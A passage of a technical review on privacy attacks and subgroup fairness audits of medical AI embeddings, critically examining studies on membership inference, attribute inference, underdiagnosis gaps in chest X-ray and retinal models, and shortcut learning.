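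The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All the non-members came from other collections, with different equipment and original sampling rates, so the attack could succeed by recognising the collection. One of the two scores is for a collection of patients with congestive heart failure, where the attack may partly have detected heart failure. It would probably also have classified people from the same study as members if their data had been left out of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the confounding and argue that revealing which institution a recording came from is itself a privacy risk. That is fair, but this risk is different from revealing whether someone's data was used in training. A useful control would be to repeat the attack with an encoder that was not trained on the collection. If the score stayed at 1.00, the result would not depend on the collection having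 been in the training data.

The tests were also small. For the masked encoders on these two collections, the shares of members detected were 0.571, 0.286, 0.429 and 0.143, or four, two, three and one out of seven. A "perfect" result therefore seems to mean detecting all seven members. The study set its threshold to allow 1% false alarms, which is hard to do reliably without hundreds of non-members.

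Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, avoided the mixture of collections in their main experiment. They attacked the predictions of supervised diagnostic models, so their results do not measure what embeddings reveal, but their method shows how an average can hide the people most at risk. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients. They then compared each model's confidence on a given record according to whether that record had been in its training subset. Assuming that both sets of confidence values follow bell curves,

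AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a logarithmic scale) with and without the record. If the two spreads are equal, a record reaches 0.95 when including it in training raises the model's confidence by about 2.3 standard deviations. A patient's score is the highest among their records.

Averaged over all records, the attack performed close to chance, but for a few patients it was nearly perfect. A few high scores barely change the average. If 1% of patients score 0.99 and everyone else scores 0.50, the average is 0.505.

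Patients with unusual records were the most exposed. Knolle and colleagues compared each group's share of the 1% of records with the highest scores with its share of the whole dataset. Among emergency department records, those of patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were 2.3 times as common in the top 1%. Black patients' records were 31% more common, and those of patients with a cancer diagnosis 18% more common. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common, although the models had been trained only to grade breast density. Small groups were generally overrepresented, which fits the idea that a model has to memorise rare cases to get them right. However, the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so rarity doesn't fully explain the pattern.

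The researchers also report that larger models exposed more patients. On a dataset of skin photographs, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from none with a small network to one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and then one in ten. But the last two figures come from versions of the same network, one using images 64 pixels wide and the other 128, so the final increase must be due to the more detailed images or some other difference in training.

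These attacks require the attacker to have the patient's record already and to be able to estimate how a model behaves with and without it. The researchers showed that the second requirement can be easy to meet. With one ready-made reference model, they attacked two public chest X-ray models and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65, though the members and non-members came from different hospitals. It is still unknown whether the same groups would be more exposed to linkage or attribute inference.

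### Reconstructing the input

The risk from reconstruction is clearest for text, because a clinical note states the patient's illnesses in words. If the encoder is public, an attacker can embed any amount of text and train a decoder to turn the embeddings back into text. The attack needs no labels and no other record of the patient. It should work better on short texts, since a few hundred numbers can specify a short sentence much more precisely than a long discharge note.

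*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) applies the same idea to genetic sequences, which are also strings of symbols. The attacker intercepts embeddings of both copies of a person's DNA at several places in the genome. A trained decoder reconstructs the sequences so that the attacker can compare them with a panel of candidates' genetic data, which contains no embeddings. The attacker could instead embed the candidates' sequences and compare embeddings directly, but the study describes this approach without testing it.

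The attacker in this study has substantial advantages because the panel always includes the target and the attacker knows the approximate length and direction of each sequence. The study also covers an attacker who does not know which parts of the genome the embeddings represent. DNA is also an extreme case because a reconstructed sequence can identify a person for life and reveals information about relatives who never agreed to any release.

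### What an informed guess would have achieved

As the chest-tube example showed, an attack should be judged by how much it reveals beyond an informed guess. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) challenged several published attacks on this basis. In these attacks, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses a model trained on it to fill in a missing field. They compared the attacks with imputation, which fills in the field from general statistics without the model. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

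The table shows how many of an attacker's 100 most confident guesses were right when the attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker can also inspect its internal values.

| Records the attacker has for learning the statistics | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
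| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model added almost nothing, but with 50 records the white-box attack was right twice as often as imputation. The model had learned statistics from its training data that a poorly informed attacker could extract. The imputation objection is therefore strongest when the attacker already knows the population well.

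This argument also applies less well to embeddings than to model parameters. Parameters mostly contain general patterns, whereas an embedding comes from one person's scan or recording and can contain facts about that person that couldn't be inferred from statistics. It is still necessary to compare an embedding's predictions with those made from basic facts, because in Apple's pulse study, age and other basic facts predicted some illnesses as well as the embedding did.

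When the attacker knows the label for the agreed task, such as a diagnosis, He and colleagues give an exact figure for the best informed guess. Let π₁ be the share of people with the sensitive attribute who have the diagnosis, π₀ the share among people without the attribute, and β = π₁ − π₀. The attacker scores people by diagnosis alone. The highest AUROC this can achieve, which they call the imputation ceiling, is

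AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2.

Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men in a release have the diagnosis, and an attacker wants to identify the women. In a random woman-man pair, the probability that only the woman has the diagnosis is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability that both have the same status is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, which matches the formula with β = 0.2. An attack on the embeddings that scores 0.58 is no evidence that they reveal more about sex than the diagnosis does.

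The ceiling can be much higher. In the New Zealand chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. The ceiling is therefore an AUROC of about 0.89. An attack that detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.85 would look impressive but do worse than using the diagnosis alone.

Imputation is not a plausible explanation for the brain-scan results. A guess of sex based on one yes-or-no label has a balanced accuracy of 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the difference in the label's rate between the sexes. Reaching the 90.9% that Bajar and colleagues report would require a |β| of about 0.82, so dementia would have to affect something like 91% of one sex and 9% of the other.

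A score above the ceiling shows that the embeddings reveal something extra, but they can still be unsafe if the score is below it. In a small example from He and colleagues, half of the patients have a diagnosis, half have a sensitive attribute, and the two are unrelated. The hospital releases one number per patient, which is 1 if the patient has exactly one of the two and 0 otherwise. The number on its own reveals nothing about the attribute, so an attack scores 0.5, which is also the ceiling. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the number to work out the attribute with certainty. An audit therefore also has to test the attack among patients with the same diagnosis.

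### What a score means for one person

The classifiers in the earlier examples were wrong about most of the people they flagged, and even a much better classifier is wrong about most of the people it flags when the illness is rare. Suppose 2% of people have the illness, and the classifier flags 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, it flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 980 of the 9,800 who are healthy, so only about 14% of those flagged have the illness.

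If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this classifier's AUROC is about 0.93, higher than any of the illness scores from sleep, pulse or step data. A flag raises the probability of illness from 2% to 14%, which could be enough for an insurer to charge more. Wrong inferences can also harm people, because the 980 healthy people flagged would then pay for an illness they don't have.

An attacker can also choose to flag fewer people. If the same classifier clears 99% of healthy people, it flags 98 healthy people and about 84 ill people, so 46% of the people it flags are ill. This is why Jayaraman and Evans counted correct answers among an attacker's most confident guesses. The stricter setting misses more than half of the people who are ill, but this matters little to an attacker who only wants a short list of likely cases.

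## Audits of error rates across patient groups

An audit compares how often a model makes mistakes in different groups of patients, usually to check whether women, older people or Black patients get worse diagnoses than others. It involves no attacker, and the people at risk are the patients the model is supposed to help. Audits of models built on embeddings have often found differences, but the size of a difference, and sometimes which group seems worse off, depends on the measure.

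### Measuring a gap

Suppose a head scores chest X-rays for pneumonia and flags every X-ray that scores above 0.55. The table shows its scores for eight men and eight women, half of whom are ill.

| | Scores of the ill | Scores of the healthy | AUROC | Missed disease | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.94 | 25% | 25% |
| Women | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.94 | 50% | 0% |

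Each woman's score is 0.2 lower than the corresponding man's. Within each sex, the head ranks the ill patient higher in 15 of 16 pairs of ill and healthy patients, so AUROC is the same for women and men. But the rate of missed disease is 25 percentage points higher for women, and the false alarm rate is higher for men by the same amount. A threshold of 0.35 for women would give both sexes the same error rates without retraining. If the head had ranked women less accurately than men, moving the threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

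Auditors of chest X-ray models also measure underdiagnosis. Many of these models score a separate label, "no finding", for X-rays that look healthy, and the underdiagnosis rate is how often a model gives this label to patients who are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, concentrated on this error because a patient whom the model calls healthy may get no treatment. Askari and Golnari calculate both rates for each group:

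missed disease = average over diseases of FN / (FN + TP)

underdiagnosis = FP₀ / (FP₀ + TN₀)

FN is the number of X-rays on which the head misses a disease that is present, and TP is the number on which it detects the disease. FP₀ is the number of abnormal X-rays that the head labels "no finding", and TN₀ is the number of abnormal X-rays that it doesn't label this way. Each gap is the group's rate minus the rate in the largest group.

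The average rate at which a classification head misses diseases can differ considerably from the rate at which it calls sick patients healthy. Suppose 100 women have both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and the head always finds the fluid but misses the pneumonia in 40 of them. It misses 0% of the fluid cases and 40% of the pneumonia cases, an average of 20%, yet it need not call any of these women healthy.

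### Google's chest X-ray encoder

Glocker, Jones and colleagues carried out an early audit of this kind in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). They compared Google's chest X-ray encoder with a DenseNet-121, a conventional network trained directly on CheXpert to diagnose disease. They used 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients.

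The researchers first looked for the directions along which each model's embeddings varied most. In both models, the first three directions mainly separated ill patients from healthy ones. The researchers then tested whether these directions also separated men from women, or any pair of the three racial groups, which made 12 comparisons per model. Ten were statistically significant for Google's encoder and four for the conventional network. The sexes differed along all three directions in Google's embeddings and along none in the conventional network's. Differences in age or disease prevalence cannot easily explain these results, because the researchers had resampled the test images to balance both.

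The team then trained three heads on Google's embeddings, one linear and two with hidden layers. They set each threshold to give a 20% false-alarm rate across all patients, and measured performance by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative differences, so if the average J were 0.60, a group 11% lower would have a J of about 0.53. The conventional network had smaller disparities. Glocker and colleagues concluded that Google's encoder may be unsafe for clinical use.

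However, the comparison favored the conventional network, whose parameters had all been tuned on 76,205 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the test data. Google provided only embeddings, so the researchers could adapt the heads but not the encoder. The heads did worse than the conventional network for every group, and much worse at detecting an enlarged heart. Most of the encoder's training X-rays, more than 700,000, came from India, which may also have contributed to the racial differences. The audit shows that these heads served some groups worse at this hospital, but the encoder's poor fit to the hospital's X-rays could be part of the reason.

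### CheXzero and the radiologists

CheXzero makes a diagnosis by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Yang and colleagues audited it on collections from three American hospitals, one in Spain and two in Vietnam. On the Boston X-rays, it underdiagnosed women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than others, and it underdiagnosed Black women even more often. Its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

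The groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis, meaning that CheXzero called their healthy X-rays abnormal less often. Women show the same pattern in the worked example, where the only problem is a shift in scores. Part of the disparity may therefore come from using one threshold for everyone.

Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings on the Spanish X-rays. The rate of missed findings differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. For breathing tubes in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, so CheXzero must have found every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, and very few of them may have come from one of the two groups.

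The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on the same 666 Stanford X-rays. CheXzero diagnosed an enlarged central chest, pleural effusion and lung opacity about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938. But the rate at which it missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as the whole collection, only about 36 came from Black patients, and even fewer of those showed any given disease. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which would be very unlikely with so few patients. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which can make a modest difference look certain.

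Three other radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, took the test described earlier, in which they guessed sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The images included equal numbers from each patient group. The radiologists had no practice at the task, whereas the probe had learned from labelled embeddings, so the test does not show how well people could do with training. The probe of CheXzero's embeddings also identified Black women, with an AUROC of 0.83. Yang and colleagues suggest that encoded sex, age and race might drive the underdiagnosis, but they did not test this.

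### Comparisons with supervised training

Some researchers expect self-supervised models to be fairer because they learn less from human labels, which can contain prejudices. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, a self-supervised model, with a supervised network of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on X-rays from Boston, where its training data came from, but the supervised network generally had smaller gaps elsewhere.

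In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison by training the same small network with and without a contrastive first stage. They used it to predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records, to tell sleep from waking with a wrist sensor, and to detect depression from phone and activity data. Their fairness measure, parity deviation, is how far the ratio of two groups' rates is from 1. If a model misses 24% of cases in one group and 20% in another, the ratio is 1.2 and the deviation is 0.2. They consider deviations of up to 0.2 acceptable.

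The contrastive stage lowered the average deviation from 0.24 to 0.21 for hospital deaths and from 0.23 to 0.17 for depression, and made no clear difference for sleep. The result for depression means little, because both models were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.534 and 0.524, and random guessing gives every group the same error rates on average.

The AUROC gap for hospital deaths narrowed because performance fell more for patients overall than for Black patients, the group that had fared worst. AUROC was 0.839 for patients overall with the supervised model and 0.829 with the self-supervised one, while for Black patients it was 0.762 and 0.759. The gap therefore shrank from 0.077 to 0.070. The smaller parity deviations may still be worthwhile, since they concern errors at a threshold, whereas AUROC measures ranking.

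Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, adapted the retinal encoder RETFound to detect diabetic eye disease in 1,416 photographs from Brazil, a country absent from its original training data. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. RETFound reached an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.653 for the other network. Its gap between the best and worst age groups was 7.5 percentage points instead of 22.3, and its gap between the sexes was 4.1 points instead of 11.8. RETFound's worst age group had an AUROC of 0.85, while the other network's worst group was below 0.60.

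The age gap widened when the team gave RETFound fewer labelled photographs.

| Share of training photographs | Overall AUROC | Gap between the sexes | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 4.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.6 points | 16.4 points |
| 50% | 0.813 | 0.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.03 points | 24.0 points |
| 10% | 0.536 | 2.4 points | 8.8 points |

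The full training set contained about 850 photographs, so a quarter of it was only about 210. More than half of all the photographs came from people aged 51 to 75, and a random quarter may include very few from the youngest and oldest groups. The apparent recovery at 10% again reflects a model that performs poorly for all age groups. Results with little training data matter because foundation models appeal most to hospitals with few labels. With a quarter of the data, RETFound still had a higher overall AUROC than the other network trained on the full set, but its age gap was slightly wider. The test set had only about 425 photographs across four age groups, so the individual figures are uncertain. The team also retrained the whole encoder, so frozen RETFound embeddings might behave differently.

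*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared six encoders on the CheXpert images that Glocker and colleagues had used. Encoders trained on medical images diagnosed disease better than those trained on everyday photographs, but had wider gaps between groups. With masked reconstruction, training on two X-ray collections instead of photographs raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.814 and widened the sex gap from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, while the race gap stayed at about 2.8. The overall gain was much larger than the increase in the sex gap, so women almost certainly got better diagnoses too, and choosing the encoder with the smallest gap would have made the model worse for both sexes.

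All six encoders did worse on women on average, although they detected pleural effusion better in women than in men. Differences by race were less consistent. Encoders trained on X-rays did better on White and Asian patients, while those trained on photographs did better on Black patients. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 foundation models on 17 datasets and found that different models tended to show the same disparities on a given dataset. Its main results concern sex, and Khan and colleagues also found that the gap between the sexes had a consistent direction. These results suggest that the patients and labels in a dataset contribute to the gap as well as the encoder.

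Khan and colleagues also froze the encoder trained by masked reconstruction on photographs and fitted only a linear head. The sex gap was then 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 when they retrained everything, and overall AUROC was much lower (0.667 compared with 0.793). Glocker and colleagues had warned that a frozen encoder is more likely to pass on its biases. This result is consistent with their warning, but weak features could also produce it.

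### Thresholds and chance in newer audits

The largest recent audit suggests that racial gaps within a hospital mostly resemble the worked example. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 117 linear heads on frozen embeddings from nine encoders, covering 13 chest X-ray findings. They set each head's threshold to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data. Within the two hospitals that record race, in Boston and at Stanford, AUROC did not differ significantly by race for any head, but false-alarm rates did for 107 heads in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, compared with 6 at Stanford.

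Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical head raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. It detected the finding in 50 of 100 affected X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 from White patients. Counting only false alarms would therefore make the heads appear to favour Hispanic patients. Differences in missed disease by race were not statistically significant overall in either hospital, perhaps because few X-rays show any given finding, which makes miss rates hard to estimate.

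Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how large a gap chance alone would produce. The difference between the best and worst group can never be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when a model serves all groups equally. In the Boston data, the median race gap in AUROC was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced 0.046. Khan and colleagues report race gaps of only about 0.03, without a significance test. Their figures cover 14 findings, which may reduce the effect of chance, but differences of a few thousandths between encoders are still too small to rank them.

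Repeated images of the same patient can also create false results. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that no real difference remained. A test that treated every image as a separate patient still found a statistically significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that accounted for repeated images.

AUROC differed significantly between age groups for 64 of the 117 heads, so adjusting thresholds would not remove those gaps. AUROC was usually similar between sexes and racial groups, though miss rates often differed. *OphMAE* (2026), which compares a newer retinal model with RETFound, also reports its largest disparities by age, with more false alarms for older patients. A study of brain scans, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), found broadly similar AUROCs across age, sex and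 racial groups, and the main gaps were between makes of scanner. It reports only AUROC, so it could have missed unequal error rates of the kind found in X-rays and retinal images.

### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Glocker and colleagues wrote that biases in the embeddings "led to" unequal performance, but their audit shows only that the two occurred together. A year earlier, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Glocker had himself warned, with Bernhardt and Jones, that groups also differ in how common disease is and how accurate the labels are. Either difference can produce a performance gap even if the model makes no use of sex or race.

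The scores a head learns to give depend partly on how common the disease is in each group. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, a well-calibrated head gives older patients higher scores on average. At a shared threshold, it will tend to detect more disease in older patients and raise more false alarms. Severity also affects detection rates. Suppose a head detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, in men and women alike. If 75% of men's cases are severe but only 25% of women's are, it will detect 80% of men's cases and 60% of women's. Glocker and colleagues balanced their test set by disease, which equalises the number of cases across groups but not their severity.

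Label errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a head detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, among both men and women. If the labels are correct for men, but 20% of the women labeled as ill are healthy, the measured detection rate for women will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%. The audit will show a gap of 14 percentage points caused entirely by the label errors. This is a realistic concern for the large X-ray collections, because software extracted many of their labels from radiologists' reports.

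Yang and colleagues also note that many of their X-rays did not meet a uniform quality standard, and that they do not know how this affected the results. Including equal numbers from each group does not ensure equal data quality. In their survey *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues point out that images from one group may be harder to interpret or less consistently labelled.

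Small groups make an audit less certain and give the model fewer examples to learn from. Yfantidou and colleagues found that the smaller a group was, the more its AUROC tended to differ from the overall figure. The difference was sometimes in the group's favour, so it is hard to tell poor learning from chance.

Pooling hospitals can produce differences between racial groups that don't appear within any one hospital. In the test data of Lotfinia and colleagues, all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. When the team combined the hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race for 40 heads, but it did so for none within either hospital. Age similarly affected comparisons by type of insurance. Within hospitals, false-alarm rates differed by insurance for 116 of the 117 heads, but for only 18 once the team compared patients of similar age. Patients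 aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients and 28% of those from Medicaid patients.

Race gaps were more persistent. When the researchers matched patients only by hospital, false-alarm rates differed significantly between races for 114 heads. When they also matched age band and X-ray view, the number fell to 88, though some of that fall may reflect the smaller groups. Age and view therefore do not explain most of the race gaps, but severity and label errors still might. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, attributes 38% of the instances of bias it collected to unrepresentative data and 19% to labels. It cautions that these figures reflect how often studies reported each source, not how much each contributes to a gap.

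Comparing encoders gives some indirect evidence. In the Boston and Stanford data, the typical race gap in false alarms was 9.2 percentage points with public encoders, 9.6 with encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and 9.3 with an encoder with random parameters. The gap therefore does not depend on what an encoder learned about race during training. However, even a random network preserves some information from an image, so the heads could still have used race.

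In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley, Glocker and colleagues (2026) more directly compared how strongly models encode race with their gaps in diagnostic performance. They built diagnostic models from different layers of a frozen RAD-DINO and probed each for race. Models using only early layers encoded race least, with an AUROC of 0.880 for identifying Black patients, compared with 0.951 for models using only late layers. But the team found no consistent relationship between encoding and performance gaps, as some of the largest gaps appeared with the early layers and others with a mixture of layers that encoded race strongly. They measured gaps only in AUROC, which could have hidden the threshold differences that Lotfinia and colleagues found. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of race encoding, because different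 layers contain different information about disease.

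## Experiments on whether encoded attributes cause unfair errors or privacy loss

Comparing error rates between groups cannot show why a gap exists, so some researchers have run experiments that change what an embedding contains, or how a head learns from it, and measure the effect. The usual fairness concern is that the embedding encodes an attribute such as age, the head uses it to make a diagnosis, and that use causes more errors for one group. The privacy concern is that an outsider could use the same encoding to learn something about a person. Probing studies leave little doubt that embeddings encode sex and age, but there is much less evidence for the later steps.

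A successful probe does not show that a model learned the attribute from medical data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that a network trained only on everyday photographs, then given a new final layer trained to predict race from chest X-rays, reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79. A disease model trained only on White patients did equally well, and a network with random parameters still reached 0.67 to 0.75.

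### What a linear head uses

Kim and colleagues' removal test measures how far diagnostic AUROC falls when a patient characteristic's linear signal is removed. They ran it on all 1,440 combinations of 24 characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six encoders.

| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
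| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing heart failure caused the largest fall, although it was harder to predict from the embeddings than sex or race. Age was well encoded and also used, since removing it caused a fall of 0.012. The best predictor of a characteristic's effect was the strength of its association with the finding in the patients' records, measured by the odds ratio. For example, if 60% of patients with heart failure and 30% of other patients have fluid around the lungs, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 3.5. The size of this association explained 51% of the variation in the falls. Among the yes-or-no characteristics, adding the strength of encoding explained less than one percentage point more. The ranking of characteristics was nearly the same for all six encoders.

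These results show what a head's accuracy depends on, but they don't necessarily show what causes its predictions. Heart failure often enlarges the heart, so removing the heart failure signal also removes evidence that a head should use to detect an enlarged heart. The removal was also only linear. An MLP could still predict sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (0.91) from the cleaned embeddings, so a nonlinear head might use information that these linear heads could not. But when the team removed five of the characteristics with a nonlinear method, sex and race still mattered least.

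Kim and colleagues tested for harm by removing race and remeasuring the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC. The gap hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. There was also no sign that encoders that used race more had larger gaps. DINOv2 had one of the two largest falls in performance after race was removed, but the smallest racial gap.

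The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of removal can hardly change an AUROC gap. The removal subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every patient in a racial group. A linear head's score is a weighted sum, so every score in the group shifts by the same amount and the ranking within the group stays the same. Retraining the head can change that ranking, but is unlikely to change it much. A head could therefore still use race in a way that changes error rates at a threshold.

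### Tests for shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the training data that a model uses instead of signs of disease, and that may not hold in other data. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in networks trained to detect pleural effusion by varying how strongly the networks encoded age. They added a second head that predicted age, and used a setting that pushed the shared layers to keep or lose information about age during training. They trained 125 of these networks and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

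The relationship was weak in the original data (rank correlation 0.22). The researchers then dropped some patients so that those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages instead, they found no significant relationship. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data and by 47% after training on the skewed data, so equally strong encoding could have very different consequences. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the association between an attribute and a disease matters more than the strength of encoding.

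Brown and colleagues also found that a model used race as a shortcut when detecting an enlarged heart. They did not find that a model used age as a shortcut when detecting acne from skin photographs, although acne patients were much younger than the others and the model's performance varied with age. The acne result is not clear-cut, because its correlation of 0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance and was close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

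The strongest evidence linking encoding to unfairness comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on Boston chest X-rays, using six training methods and many settings. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease. The reported correlations ranged from 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung to 0.82 for age in identifying healthy X-rays. A training setting could have affected both encoding and fairness, so these correlations do not establish that encoding caused the gaps. But methods that deliberately removed group information also narrowed the gaps, with little loss of AUROC.

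Studies of frozen encoders have not found the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of attaching diagnostic heads to RAD-DINO. With a linear head on the original embedding, a probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.893. Adding an MLP lowered this to 0.809, and combining several layers of the encoder raised it to 0.946. Neither change consistently widened or narrowed the diagnostic gaps.

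Differences in fairness measures may explain much of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold. Gupta and colleagues measured AUROC, as did Kim and colleagues in their removal test, but AUROC misses shifts in a whole group's scores. The studies also differed in how they trained their models. Brown and colleagues and the 2024 study trained whole networks, which can come to rely more on an attribute during training, whereas a frozen encoder cannot change.

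Automatic detection has not settled this question. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit that applies 13 shortcut detectors to medical embeddings, found none reliable for every kind of shortcut. Three of them reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

With language models, researchers can change the internal representation of an attribute and see how the output changes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes such an experiment on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model asked to write short descriptions of imaginary patients. The researchers took the model's internal values for the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them in one layer, at the last part of the disease's name. At normal strength this did not change the patient's gender, but at double strength or more it did so in every description. In an example about multiple sclerosis, the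 other details hardly changed. The model therefore uses this representation when it writes a patient's gender, but this result does not show whether it also uses the representation to make worse medical decisions for women or men.

### Encoding and membership inference

Askari and Golnari measured encoding, diagnostic gaps and exposure to membership inference on the same models. They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. They computed embeddings with BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO for both sets of images, and with DINOv2 for CheXpert only. For each combination of encoder and head type, they trained 200 heads on random halves of 10,500 patients and scored each patient's exposure using Knolle and colleagues' method.

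They then gave each patient an encoding score, which was the probability a linear probe assigned to the patient's true group, corrected for group size. If encoding exposes people, patients with higher scores should be easier to identify as members of the training data. They adjusted the comparison for the number of images, the number of findings, the size of the patient's group and how unusual the patient's embedding was.

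An ordinary significance test cannot show that two things are unrelated, because it can also fail to find a relationship when there is too little data. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a range of effects too small to matter and check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. With a range of −0.1 to 0.1, a correlation of 0.02 passes if its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09 but fails if the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.19. Neither result is statistically significant. Askari and Golnari used this range and also required that encoding explain less than 1% of the variation in exposure, even at the upper end of its confidence interval.

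All 72 associations on CheXpert passed. The largest correlation was 0.035, and encoding explained less than 0.2% of the variation in exposure. On the NIH data, 22 of 28 correlations passed. The other six all involved age in MLP heads trained for a long time, where patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed.

The 72 tests reuse the same 15,000 patients with different encoders, heads and random splits, so they are not independent. Some were unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed. RAD-DINO encodes sex so well that nearly every patient's score must be close to 1, so ranking patients by that score mostly ranks tiny differences. Age and race provide better tests because the probe's accuracy on them varies more between patients, and the results for them were the same.

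Exposure depended much more on the head and how long it was trained. The table shows results from one random split for heads trained on RAD-DINO embeddings of CheXpert. An epoch is roughly one pass through the training data, and the last column counts patients for whom the attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.9.

| Head | Diagnostic AUROC | Membership inference AUROC | Highly exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
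| Linear, 30 epochs | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| MLP with 8 hidden units, 30 epochs | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| MLP with 64 hidden units, 30 epochs | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| MLP with 512 hidden units, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| MLP with 512 hidden units, 30 epochs | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the largest head for 30 epochs instead of five left its diagnostic AUROC unchanged but exposed most of the patients. A hospital using these embeddings could therefore reduce the privacy risk by choosing a linear head or stopping training earlier, sometimes without lowering diagnostic AUROC. With BiomedCLIP on the NIH data, however, stopping early lowered it by about 0.02.

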